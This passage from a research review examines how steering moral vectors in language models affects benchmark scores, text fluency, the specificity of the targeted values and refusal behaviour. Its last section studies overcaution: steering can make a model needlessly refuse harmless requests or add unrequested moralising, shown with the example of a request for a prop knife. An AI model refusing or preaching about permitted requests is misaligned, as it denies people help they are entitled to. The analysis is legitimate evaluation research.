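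The unsteered model scored 68.8% on MMLU. Steering at an alpha of −5 lowered the score to 67.7% with the vector for spelled-out benefits, 65.8% with the vector for vivid suffering and 65.7% with the vector for family ties. HellaSwag scores also fell at the extremes of alpha, although light steering with two of the vectors raised them by less than a point.

The ETHICS average conceals much larger changes:

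| ETHICS task | Unsteered | Benefits vector, −5 | Suffering vector, −5 | Suffering vector, +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 70.8% | 65.6% | 58.6% | 72.0% |
| Utilitarianism | 70.1% | 61.5% | 68.9% | 61.2% |
| Virtue | 86.8% | 80.8% | 86.6% | 78.3% |
| Deontology | 49.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Justice | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Average | 65.5% | 61.5% | 62.8% | 62.2% |

Subtracting the suffering vector lowered the score on the commonsense task by 12.2 points, but the average across tasks by only 2.7. Scores on the deontology and justice tasks stay at the level of guessing between two answers at all 11 steering strengths, so including them makes the average change smaller. Without them, the average loss from subtracting the benefits vector rises from 4.0 points to 6.6. Even the 4.0-point loss is above the reported range of 1 to 3.

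Some of these changes may be intended effects of steering rather than damage. General damage should lower a score whether the vector is added or subtracted, but commonsense accuracy fell when Sauter and Schirmer subtracted the suffering vector and rose slightly when they added it. Giving less weight to suffering may well change how a model judges everyday wrongs, and changing such judgments is roughly the vector's purpose. ETHICS scores therefore reflect both the intended effect and any damage, so MMLU is the cleaner measure of lost ability.

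### Moral vectors and random vectors

La Cava and Tagarelli compared how much a moral vector and three random vectors lowered scores on shortened versions of six benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC (science questions), WinoGrande (pronoun reference), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths). At a relative strength of 0.10, the past-conduct vector lowered scores by an average of 0.92% across eight models, the six benchmarks and both steering directions, while the random vectors lowered them by 0.95%. These are percentages of the unsteered score, so a loss of 0.92% takes a model from 65% to about 64.4%.

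La Cava and Tagarelli measured the two figures slightly differently. They set the moral vector's length using activations on their own moral prompts, but set the random vectors' length using activations on the benchmark questions. When they used the benchmark questions for the moral vector too, performance dropped by 0.34% on average. They also added the random vectors but did not test subtracting them. Neither difference suggests that the moral vector is more harmful than the random vectors.

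The changes with the moral vector and with random vectors are also correlated across the eight models, at about 0.88. Ministral 8B lost the most in both cases, 3.71% with the moral vector and 4.51% with random ones, while OLMo 2 1B improved in both, by 1.48% and 1.21%. How much a model loses at this strength seems to depend more on the model and the chosen layer than on what the vector represents.

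Results for single tests are too noisy to support more specific conclusions. Subtracting the vector cut Ministral's ARC score by 13.5%, but adding it raised the score by 0.4%. Qwen 2.5 7B gained 11.9% on TruthfulQA when steered in one direction and lost 7.1% in the other. Each shortened test has so few questions that a handful of changed answers can produce swings of this size.

The comparison with random vectors also covers only one steering strength. At the strength that gave each model its best moral effect, the average loss was 2.31%, and Gemma 2 9B lost 7.75% at a strength of 0.25. La Cava and Tagarelli did not test random vectors at those strengths, so moral content could add to the loss when steering is stronger.

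### What causes the loss?

If a random vector does as much harm as a moral one, the simplest explanation is that the harm comes from the disturbance itself. *Why Steering Works* (2026) develops this idea. Training leaves a model's activations in a limited region of the space, which the paper calls a manifold, and the later layers have learned to process only activations from that region. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, which takes it outside the region if it moves far enough. The paper assumes that the model's ability decays with the distance, and that the rate can differ between adding and subtracting the vector. An activation may lie closer to the edge on one side, which could explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Base lost four times as much when Yu and colleagues subtracted the vector as when they added it.

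A rival explanation is that some steering vectors overlap with directions the model uses for other tasks. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of stress tests for steering methods, measures this overlap. It computes the direction in which a small change to the activation would most affect performance on a capability task, then checks how closely the steering vector aligns with it. If overlap is the main cause, two vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage to the model's other abilities. The sparse-feature result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fits this account, since those features did several times as much damage as the ordinary vector at the same relative strength. But Yu and colleagues steered at layer 16 in one case and layer 14 in the other, so the choice of layer may explain the difference.

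*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates how far steering turns an activation from how much it lengthens it. The turn controls the concept, while the length affects whether the model still works. When the turn was large, forcing the activation back to its original length could sharply worsen the model's text predictions and task performance, and letting it grow a little often avoided this. Sauter and Schirmer's method always restores the original length, so part of their loss at strong settings could come from the rescaling.

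For weak steering and multiple-choice tests, the disturbance account is better supported, but only by one experiment at one steering strength. Comparison with random vectors is also a lenient test, as Turner and colleagues showed with their keystroke vector.

### Why multiple-choice tests miss damaged text

A multiple-choice score usually depends on a single prediction per question, so the model doesn't have to write more than one word. The model processes the question once, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. The answer counts as correct if the right letter is more probable than each of the other three, even if all four are improbable.

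Errors can build up when a model writes longer text. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so one odd word can lead to another, and in many set-ups the steering vector is applied again at every step. Suppose steering causes a serious slip in 1% of predictions. This would barely change the score on a test with one-letter answers, but in an answer of 300 tokens, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A one-letter test also can't detect repetition, drift away from the subject or sentences that never end, because these faults only appear in longer text.

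*Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards various personas and measured both MMLU scores and the coherence of the models' writing. MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% for every persona except one prone to hallucination (making things up), even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths.

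Perplexity, which is computed from cross-entropy and measures how badly a model predicts a text, was little better at tracking coherence. It showed no clear relationship with coherence, although in Llama it roughly followed the decline in coherence when the vector was added. This also limits what an operator can learn about fluency from the theory of loss, which measures damage by cross-entropy.

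Steering can severely lower a model's score on knowledge tests. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), an automatic method of steering with sparse features cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MMLU from 66.1% to 24.7% when the target was an "educational" style, and to 33.3% for an "emotional" one. Coherence scores also fell sharply. A large fall on MMLU is therefore a reliable warning, though a stable score is weak evidence that the model still writes well.

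The moral-steering studies rely heavily on weak evidence. Yu and colleagues steered only one token and read a one-letter answer. La Cava and Tagarelli's GSM8K test requires the model to write out a solution, and the average loss was about 2.2% with both the moral vector and random ones. But they steered only the prompt, not the tokens the model generated, so the model avoided the repeated steering that can derail a long answer.

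### Fluency in written answers

The largest set of scores for written text comes from Bas and Novak's study of 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared steering with simply telling a model which character or trait to adopt, using both Llama and a GPT-4 model for the prompted answers. GPT-4.1's average scores for the answers, out of 100, were:

| Measure | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.3 | about 88 |
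| Relevance to the question | 44.0 | 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models |

Steered answers were often repetitive or did not follow from what came before. They also became less relevant because the model often stopped addressing the user's question and produced only the steered behaviour.

These numbers are a poor estimate of how much moral steering harms knowledge and fluency. Most of the 50 behaviours were not moral. The misaligned ones come closest, but Bas and Novak do not give coherence scores for them separately. They describe the scores as aggregates across all trials, and their trials included strengths at which coherence was near zero. If the averages cover that whole range, they overstate the damage at a sensible strength. The scores do show that steering can damage written text far more than any of the moral studies found it to damage performance on knowledge tests.

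Other work suggests that the damage varies with the steering strength, the model and the trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews early results from Panickssery and colleagues, in which steering at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points, but both GPT-4 and human readers found the writing worse at large strengths. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), 12 of 288 matched sets of answers included an answer that failed to end properly, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1. The study removed them before judging the rest, which is reasonable for measuring how behaviour changed, but the behaviour scores therefore leave out the worst damage.

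Steering does not always damage the model's output. *Where to Steer* (2026), which chooses the layer to steer separately for each input, found no change in fluency, repetition or coherence after steering, using GPT-5.5 as the judge.

Two studies test written answers after steering towards plainly moral traits or values. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama and Qwen models towards honesty and compassion and checked general ability with MMLU and two tests of written answers. One of its methods preserved ability when the target was compassion, but when the target was honesty, it preserved ability in Qwen and reduced it in Llama. A result for one moral trait in one model is therefore a poor guide to other traits or models.

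Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on requests in which two values conflict, such as privacy and autonomy. Their method sets the activation's component along the chosen direction to a fixed value at every token of the prompt and the answer, rather than adding a fixed amount. At a strength of 0.30, that value is 30% of the activation's usual length. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, scored coherence from 0 to 100.

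Unsteered written answers averaged 91. Steering every token along random directions at strength 0.40 lowered the average to between 88 and 90, while steering along the value directions at strengths up to 0.40 lowered it to as little as about 78. At 0.30, answers steered towards the first value in each pair scored 84 or 85, against 88 for random directions of matched size. On La Cava and Tagarelli's benchmark questions, by contrast, a moral vector lowered scores no more than a random one did. The disturbance account may therefore explain the loss of knowledge better than the loss of fluency. But the two experiments differ in strength, method and model, so only a study that ran both kinds of test on the same vectors could show whether this is right.

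### Is the moral effect just damaged text?

If steering damages text, the damage could account for some of the apparent moral change. An answer that trails off into repetition gives no dangerous instructions, so a judge might rate it as more harmless. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces degenerate text, which a judge looking for hallucination may count as a success.

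Testing a vector in both directions is a simple way to tell real control from damage. Control should move a score in opposite directions when the vector is added and subtracted, while damage tends to move it the same way. *How Far Can You Steer?* has an example of each. The average sycophancy score was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added, as expected from control. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted, which looks much more like damage.

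Moral vectors mostly pass this check. Reversing the vector usually moved the ratings that Yu and colleagues measured, and the choices that La Cava and Tagarelli measured, in the opposite direction. But both results come from option probabilities, so there was no written text for steering to damage. The case is harder when a judge reads whole answers.

Che and Wu checked whether the effect survived when they discarded answers with a coherence below 85. They steered on ten pairs of values, with about 20 requests per pair and two answers to each request at every steering strength. Kimi K2.6 scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two values, and the outcome was the difference between the scores.

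The effect remained after filtering. Steering against the value ranked first in their written constitution shifted the outcome by −16.0 to −24.2 points, depending on steering strength, compared with −5.9 to +0.2 points for random directions. In the other direction, the effect still grew with strength.

The negative shifts are more convincing than the positive ones. In nine of the ten pairs, the second-ranked value is helpfulness or the user's autonomy, so steering against the first value should make the model more willing to do what the user asks. Garbled text is unlikely to be mistaken for better help, though it could be mistaken for caution.

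Che and Wu acknowledge that filtering selects answers by their quality after steering has already affected that quality. The remaining answers may come from easier requests, or from cases where the vector had little effect, which would make the true effect look smaller. Filtering could also exaggerate a shift towards harmlessness, because Che and Wu left refusals in the data, and short refusals are easy to keep coherent, so filtering could raise their share. The same judge scored coherence and values. In addition, 54% of the answers reached the 300-token limit, so any faults that would have appeared later in those answers were not seen.

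Given the filtered result, broken text is unlikely to explain the whole moral effect, at least in this model at this layer. A better test would set the steering strength in advance, use new requests, and have separate judges score the values and the writing.

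## Does a moral vector control the value it is named after?

A moral vector often controls something broader than the value it is named after. In one study, vectors for opposed ethical theories had nearly the same effect on the models' answers, because each mostly represented a general request to apply a theory. A vector for a character's good conduct did better, and usually moved moral choices further than a vector for pleasant events. Moral foundations overlap to different degrees, and loyalty and authority overlap almost completely. Some vectors built from multiple-choice questions mainly push the model toward a particular answer letter.

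### Using the rival as the control

Outperforming a random control does not show which idea is responsible for a vector's effect. Suppose a vector for Kantian duty raises the Kantian score of a model's answers by 0.20, a random vector raises it by 0.02, and a vector for utilitarian welfare raises it by 0.18. Nearly all of the duty vector's gain would then come from something the two moral vectors have in common.

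In their competing-target test, Xu and Sun use the vectors for two rival targets as controls for each other. They make both vectors in the same way from the same situations and score every answer for both targets. The Kantian vector's specificity is the Kantian score it produces minus the Kantian score the utilitarian vector produces. They compute the utilitarian vector's specificity the same way and average the two.

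Averaging the two specificities keeps a stronger vector from being mistaken for a more specific one. If the Kantian vector raised both theories' scores by 0.20 and the utilitarian vector raised both by 0.10, their specificities would be +0.10 and −0.10, respectively. The average would be zero, as it should be, because neither vector raises its own theory's score more than the other's.

To check that the scores can distinguish the two theories, Xu and Sun also prompted the unsteered models to apply one or the other. The judge scores the reasons in each answer from 0 to 1, and gives no credit for mentioning Kant or for reaching the verdict a Kantian would reach. Deceiving a friend might be wrong under both theories, under one because it treats the friend merely as a means and under the other because the lie would do more harm than good.

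Xu and Sun define "no difference" using a margin of 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half of one of the judge's six points. They count a pair of vectors as lacking useful specificity only if the upper confidence bound falls below that margin and a second statistical test agrees.

### Duty against welfare

They ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, steering at layer 20 of 32. The situations came from two public collections, one of dilemmas written by experts and one of scenarios with two possible actions. They used 64 situations to build the vectors and tested the main setting on 32 others:

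| Model | Specificity of written instructions | Specificity of vectors | Upper bound for vectors | Pairs of identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The vectors hardly separated the theories, while the instructions did so almost completely. The last column gives the share of cases in which the two vectors produced the same answer word for word. At half the strength, on the first eight test situations, the share was 20% in Llama, 19% in OLMo and 59% in Qwen. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these matching answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the text identically. Most of Qwen's matching answers were the same as the unsteered answer, which shows only that the vectors were too weak to change it.

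In one test case, OLMo plays a teacher who suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, the model chooses to follow the policy, and its reasons score 0.83 for both theories. When instructed to reason as a Kantian, it writes about universal laws and treating the student as a means, and the scores change to 1.00 and 0.00. Steering with either vector leaves the original scores unchanged and changes only a few phrases of the unsteered answer.

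However, the main experiment is easier to pass than it looks, because a vector that barely affects the answers can't differ much from its rival. The strongest dose had a relative strength of 0.20 in Llama, 0.11 in OLMo and only 0.05 in Qwen. In nearly every condition, the combined change in the two scores stayed below 1/12. Three settings showed gains of 0.09 to 0.10 on the four situations Xu and Sun used for planning, but all three gains turned slightly negative on new situations.

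In stronger follow-up tests, Xu and Sun added the average difference at its full original length and at twice that length. At full length, specificity was between 0.02 and 0.03 in all three models. At double length, it was 0.06 in Llama, 0.14 in OLMo and 0.05 in Qwen. OLMo's double-length result exceeds the margin, but one of its vectors damaged the text beyond the study's quality limits. Both vectors also lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more.

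### Why the vectors act alike

An instruction to apply Kantian ethics differs from a neutral request in the contrast set both by requiring an ethical theory and by specifying which one. Subtracting the neutral activations leaves both differences in the vector.

Simple algebra separates them. Let K be the Kantian vector and U the utilitarian one. Their shared part is the average, s = (K + U)/2, and their distinguishing part is half the difference, d = (K − U)/2. It follows that

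K = s + d and U = s − d.

Suppose both vectors have length 1, and let c be their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The squared length of K − U is 1 + 1 − 2c. Since d is half of K − U, its squared length is a quarter of that:

|d|² = (2 − 2c)/4 = (1 − c)/2.

The same steps give |s|² = (1 + c)/2. Since s and d are at right angles and |s|² and |d|² add up to 1, they divide the vector's squared length between them.

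Xu and Sun report that the distinguishing part accounts for 5 to 8% of the squared length. The formula converts this to a cosine of about 0.84 to 0.90. They measured average cosines of 0.90 in Llama, 0.85 in OLMo and 0.90 in Qwen.

The Kantian and utilitarian vectors have a cosine of 0.90, so they can be drawn as (0.975, 0.224) and (0.975, −0.224), where the first number is the part they share and the second is the part that distinguishes them. At an alpha of 3, the Kantian vector moves an activation by (2.92, 0.67) and the utilitarian vector by (2.92, −0.67), so choosing between them changes only the sign of the smaller number.

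In all three models, swapping Kant for utilitarianism changed the vector less than either of two incidental changes did. Vectors for the same theory had an average cosine of only 0.70 to 0.84 when the instruction was moved from before the situation to after it, and 0.65 to 0.82 when the situations came from a different collection.

### What the shared part contains

To identify the shared part, Xu and Sun compared it with the effects of other instructions. It pointed in much the same direction as the effect of a request to apply an unnamed ethical theory. It was less similar to the effect of a nonmoral paragraph as long as the theories' definitions, so the extra text alone does not explain it. Virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement also shared this part. At every layer, the shared part accounted for at least six times as much of the squared length of the Kantian and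 utilitarian vectors as the part that depended on the theory.

The component that the ethical instructions share isn't purely ethical. Instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective also share a large component, and the two components have a cosine similarity of about 0.7. The vectors may therefore represent something closer to "apply a framework" than "be moral". Steering with such a vector could well make a model moralise without making it more Kantian or more utilitarian.

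Adding the shared part alone also moved answers towards the Kantian side, by a seventh to a third as much as a written instruction did. Some of this is a general effect of disturbing the model, since random vectors of the same length lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one and produced about a tenth of the instruction's effect. The shared part had a clearly larger effect than random vectors only in OLMo. Still, an operator who adds the "utilitarian" vector may get slightly more Kantian answers.

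### Steering with the difference alone

Steering with d, which leaves out the shared part that may cause the problem, works only partly. At its original length, d recovered about a tenth of the separation that written instructions achieved, no more than a random vector did. At larger multiples, it recovered a quarter to four tenths while the text stayed within the quality limits, whereas random vectors of comparable length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times its original length, d recovered just under half in Llama and Qwen, but the text had deteriorated by then, and every answer from OLMo ran to the token limit.

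The small size of d is only part of the explanation, because even in isolation the direction has a weak influence on which theory the model applies. To check whether a poor estimate of the direction caused this, Xu and Sun used the exact difference between a model's activations under the two instructions for the same situation. This worked no better than the averaged vector.

They then replaced the activation of the last prompt token, at every layer, with the one it would have had under the written instruction. The probabilities for the first word of the answer necessarily matched those of the instructed model. But the side taken in the full answers barely changed, and the replacements for the two theories differed by no more than 0.02 in specificity. A model that follows a written instruction can keep attending to the instruction's tokens while it writes. A vector added at the end of the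 prompt does not supply those tokens, which is one reason a prompt can work better for choosing a theory.

### Optimism and pessimism

The method itself can separate rival targets. Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, again by contrasting each instruction with a neutral one. These two vectors had a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.5, so the distinguishing part held 25 to 40% of the squared length. The table compares the specificity of the tone vectors with that of the theory vectors on the same eight test situations:

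| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories, written instruction | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Theories, vectors at original length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Theories, vectors at double length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tones, written instruction | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tones, vectors at original length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tones, vectors at double length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Each tone vector moved the answers towards its own tone. With the vectors at double length, the pair had 25% to 40% of the effect of the written instructions in every model, without unusual damage to the text. Xu and Sun's second judge reached the same conclusion.

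This comparison shows that steering can sometimes distinguish between competing targets. It also suggests a warning sign that an operator can check before generating any text. Two vectors with a cosine near 0.9 are unlikely to have clearly different effects at ordinary strengths. A low cosine is less informative, because two directions can differ widely even if neither has much influence on behaviour.

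### How far the result reaches

The evidence is strongest for weak steering. The study tested only the main setting on all 32 situations, and most of the other experiments used eight. At the vectors' original length, the confidence intervals for OLMo and Qwen run from slightly below zero to just above the margin, so a small useful difference remains possible. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and every steering method added to or replaced activations in a fixed way. A trained intervention might separate the theories better.

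The judges are another weak point. The correlation between the two judges was only 0.22 to 0.34 on the Kantian score, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 on the utilitarian score, and no human readers scored the answers independently. The judges also disagreed about whether steering raised or lowered the utilitarian score in OLMo and Qwen. But they agreed that the vectors lacked useful specificity and that the written instructions had plenty of it. The identical answers and the cosines, which don't depend on a judge, support the same conclusion.

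Earlier studies reported more success in moving models between ethical theories. Xu and Sun attribute part of the difference to measurement. One of those studies checked which theory an answer named, and another used a classifier that assigned each answer to a single ethical school. A single label cannot show that an answer applies both theories more strongly.

They also describe related work by Xu, Alexander Rusnak and Frédéric Kaplan, which covered 11 models and six moral systems. Those researchers built directions by contrasting one moral system with another, which should remove the general request to apply a theory. The directions could still be substituted for one another, and they acted through a small shared set of directions related to approval and disapproval, so removing the request may leave a second shared component. In a separate paper, the same three researchers found that classifiers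 trained to read an ethical theory from activations partly detect the wording of benchmark templates, so a classifier's success is weak evidence that the model represents the theory itself.

### Good conduct or pleasant events?

Pleasantness could also explain the effect of La Cava and Tagarelli's past-conduct vector. A story about a good deed is also happier than a neutral one, and a model steered toward cheerfulness might choose kinder actions. To test this, they built a second vector from people's accounts of favourable events with no moral content, minus neutral counterparts. They added it at the same layer and with the same length as the moral vector, and measured its effect on the same decisions.

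The moral vector had the larger effect on the probability of the moral action in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and steering direction. Both exceptions were in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the difference was too uncertain to show which effect was larger. When effects were measured in log odds, the moral vector had the larger effect in 15 of the 16 combinations.

Subtracting its advantage from its total effect shows what the pleasantness vector did. All figures are percentage points, and a positive number means movement in the intended direction:

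| Model and steering direction | Moral vector | Advantage over pleasantness | Pleasantness vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, added | 17.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ministral 8B, added | 9.0 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Ministral 8B, subtracted | 12.9 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, subtracted | 16.4 | 17.3 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B, added | 1.9 | 3.3 | −1.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B, subtracted | 1.5 | 4.2 | −2.7 |

In Gemma 2 2B, steering toward pleasantness alone produced more than 40% of the moral vector's gain. In OLMo 2 1B, it had the opposite effect, so the moral vector's advantage over this control was larger than the moral vector's own gain. A large advantage can therefore come from the control lowering the result, as well as from the moral vector raising it.

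The choice of steering layer also favours the moral vector. La Cava and Tagarelli chose the layer partly because the moral vector beat the pleasantness vector there on a separate set of decisions. The final 120 pairs were new, so the result is not circular, but the pleasantness vector might have done better at a layer chosen for it.

When the prompt simply described the deed to the model, a good deed had a clearly larger effect than a pleasant event in only two of the eight models. The vector is apparently more specific than the stories it came from, perhaps because it averages over many of them. The test supports the claim that the vector carries something about moral conduct. But pleasantness is fairly different from moral goodness, so the test leaves open whether the vector could distinguish between virtues such as honesty and generosity. Answering that would require a competing-target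 test between two virtues.

### Overlap between moral foundations

The five moral foundations are more alike, and Yu and colleagues measured how far apart they are in each of their 14 models. They built a vector for each pair of foundations, such as loyalty minus authority. Then they gave the model Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation, and computed how far each post's activation lay along the vector. If the model represents the two foundations differently, posts about loyalty should lie further along the vector than posts about authority.

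They expressed the gap between the two groups of scores in standard deviations and kept the layer where it was largest. For loyalty and authority, the gap ranged from 0.06 to 0.27 across the 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 0.07, compared with 0.82 for sanctity and authority. If the scores follow bell curves, a gap of 0.07 means that a random loyalty post outscores a random authority post about 52% of the time. With a gap of 0.82, the figure is about 72%.

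The wider pattern does not match the theory's grouping of the foundations. The theory groups care with fairness, but fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. Sanctity was separate from the other four foundations in 12 models, although the theory groups it with loyalty and authority. Roughly, in most of the models, care and sanctity are each separate, while fairness, loyalty and authority cluster together. Yu and colleagues suspect that training which rewards compliance draws these three closer.

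These distances describe how a model sorts text, so they do not prove that a loyalty vector would also raise the model's ratings of authority. A small gap could also arise because a vector built from one-sentence scenarios transfers badly to Reddit posts. Other results in the study suggest this problem. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored lower than posts about social convention at 33% of the layers on average, when they should have scored higher, compared with only 4% of the layers in the instruct version.

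Even so, the default assumption should be that steering loyalty may also steer authority, and vice versa. The questionnaire results reported earlier can't rule this out, because a loyalty vector that raises the loyalty score might raise the authority score just as much. A researcher could test for this by comparing the loyalty score under the loyalty vector with the loyalty score under the authority vector, following the logic of Xu and Sun's test.

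The sparse features closest to each foundation's direction give another reason to doubt the vectors' names. Some fit well, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress, which both belong under care. Others are narrower than the foundation or only share its subject. In the Qwen models, one authority feature responds to mentions of governments and national leaders, and others to the founding of institutions. In the base version of Llama, a sanctity feature responds to the religious education of Christian children. A text can mention a president without expressing respect for authority, so a vector that draws on such features may change the topics of a model's output more than the values it expresses.

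### Values and answer letters

A vector built from multiple-choice questions can fail in a more basic way, by encoding the answer format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with NormBank, a collection of social norms in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

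They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify such cases by answering A for taboo, B for normal or C for expected. They recorded the activation just before the model answered and subtracted the average for one class from the average for another. The prompts don't contain an answer, but the model is about to write C for one class and A for the other, so the difference between the averages may represent the letter as well as the judgment.

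To separate the effect of the judgment from that of the letter, they kept the vector fixed and changed what the letters meant. If A now stands for "expected", a vector that carries the judgment should favour A, while one that carries the letter should still favour C. The table shows the average change in log odds after subtracting the effect of random vectors. A change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

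| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Push towards the old letter | Push towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

In the first row, the two explanations predict the same result, so a researcher who never changed the letters would see a large and apparently moral effect. In the other rows, the vector mostly follows the letter, and in the last two it works against the meaning it was built to promote. Part of the effect remained when Gao and colleagues replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3: the vector favoured the symbol in the same position, though less strongly. In this broader test, Qwen2.5-7B was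 the only model that followed the meaning more than the symbol.

As with the ethical theories, a small component of the vector, with 15.4% of its squared length, produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest of the vector produced 1.0%. Removing the small component also weakened the push towards the intended meaning, so it did not reveal a hidden moral effect. The same happened when the vector was taken from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the question and the options. The letter effect fell by 98.3%, and the already small effect on meaning fell by more than half.

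With Social Chemistry 101, a collection of actions that people have judged bad, acceptable or good, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter under all five reassignments. The choice of layer may partly explain the difference from NormBank. Gao and colleagues steered mostly at middle layers in the Social Chemistry test, and the NormBank vectors also followed meaning more than letters halfway through the models. At later layers, where a model is closer to choosing its next token, the NormBank vectors followed the letters more. But the two tests also differed in steering strength and in how the examples were paired, so the cause remains uncertain.

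The main moral-steering studies have some protection against this error. Yu and colleagues built their vectors from plain scenarios without answer options, and Xu and Sun scored free text. La Cava and Tagarelli's study is more at risk because, in six of its eight models, the vector comes from the last token of a prompt that lists the options. However, they rotated the labels both when building the vector and when testing it. A vector that merely favoured "A" would make the moral action more likely in one rotation and less likely in the others, so it could not produce a consistent gain.

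Changing the letters does not show whether a vector affects what a model writes freely. Gao and colleagues retested three of the vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues in two Llama 2 models. The sycophancy vector showed the same conflict between written answers and multiple-choice results as before. The refusal vector showed the opposite conflict, making the refusing option much more likely to be chosen without increasing refusals in written answers (−0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with an interval that includes zero). Human ratings of 180 written answers agreed closely with those of the three language-model judges, so poor judging is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

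## Does moral steering cause needless refusals and preaching?

Steering a model directly towards refusal makes it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. But in one study, vectors for moral foundations reduced needless refusals, and in another, vectors for ethical theories left refusals unchanged. No published study appears to have measured whether moral steering makes a model preach.

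### Refusing, preaching and answering a moral question

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, give the example of someone who asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, which sounds dangerous but is harmless. A model over-refuses if it declines, and it preaches if it gives the instructions but adds unrequested moral commentary, such as a warning about glorifying violence. Moral language is appropriate when the question calls for it, as when someone asks whether to report a friend for cheating and the model discusses loyalty and fairness.

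To measure over-refusal, researchers give a model harmless requests that sound dangerous and count how many it refuses. XSTest, a common test, contains 250 such requests and 200 unsafe ones, so a model can't do well by accepting everything. The simplest way to count refusals is to search the answers for stock apologies such as "I'm sorry". This is quick, but it can count a sympathetic answer to someone whose dog is dying as a refusal, and it can miss evasive answers that contain no stock phrase. Some studies therefore have a language model classify the answers, with a separate category for partial help.

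Preaching has no standard test, but *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moral appeals in many kinds of text, offers a usable definition. A passage moralises if it uses moral values to support an open or implied demand. If a user asked about a knife for a play, "out of respect for victims of violence, you should choose another prop" would count, but "blunt the blade before rehearsals" would not. A measure of preaching would also have to check that the user had not asked for a moral opinion.

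On moral questions, a judge can score the moral reasoning, as Xu and Sun did with their dilemmas. Steering is meant to produce high scores on these questions, so they should not count as a side effect.

### Why caution spreads to harmless requests

Suppose an operator wants to make a model more careful and builds a harmlessness vector from the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and ordinary requests. If the harmful requests mention weapons and poisons and the ordinary ones mostly don't, the vector will represent dangerous subjects as well as harmful intent. Steering with it may then make the model refuse a harmless request that mentions a weapon, such as a request for a prop knife.

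A simple example shows what follows. Each request has a position along the vector's direction, and the model refuses anything above 5:

| Request | Unsteered | Vector added (+2) | Vector subtracted (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake recipe | 0, answered | 2, answered | −2, answered |
| A prop knife | 4, answered | 6, refused | 2, answered |
| Help with hurting someone | 6, refused | 8, refused | 4, answered |

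A fixed vector shifts the model's activations by the same amount for every request, so it can't widen the gap between a harmless request about a prop knife and a harmful request. Adding the vector makes the model refuse the prop knife request needlessly, and subtracting it makes the model comply with the harmful one.

Cao, Yang and Zhao (2025) note in *SCANS* that when a model is about to refuse a safe request by mistake, its final activation may be indistinguishable from the one for an unsafe request.

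However, a model can treat a request as more harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) steered harmless instructions along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Steering along the refusal direction generally caused more refusals than steering along the harmfulness direction, which did not always cause one. The study suggests that models base refusals partly on a harmfulness signal, which is sometimes not enough by itself. A vector that makes a model more sensitive to harm may therefore cause fewer needless refusals than one that targets refusal directly.

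### Steering towards refusal

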